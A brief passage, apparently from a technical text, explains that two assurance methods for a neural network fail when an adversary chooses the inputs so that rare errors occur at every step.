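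Both methods assume that the labelled data reflect the mistakes the network will make in use. An attacker that chooses the observations can make a rare mistake happen at every step, and then neither guarantee holds.
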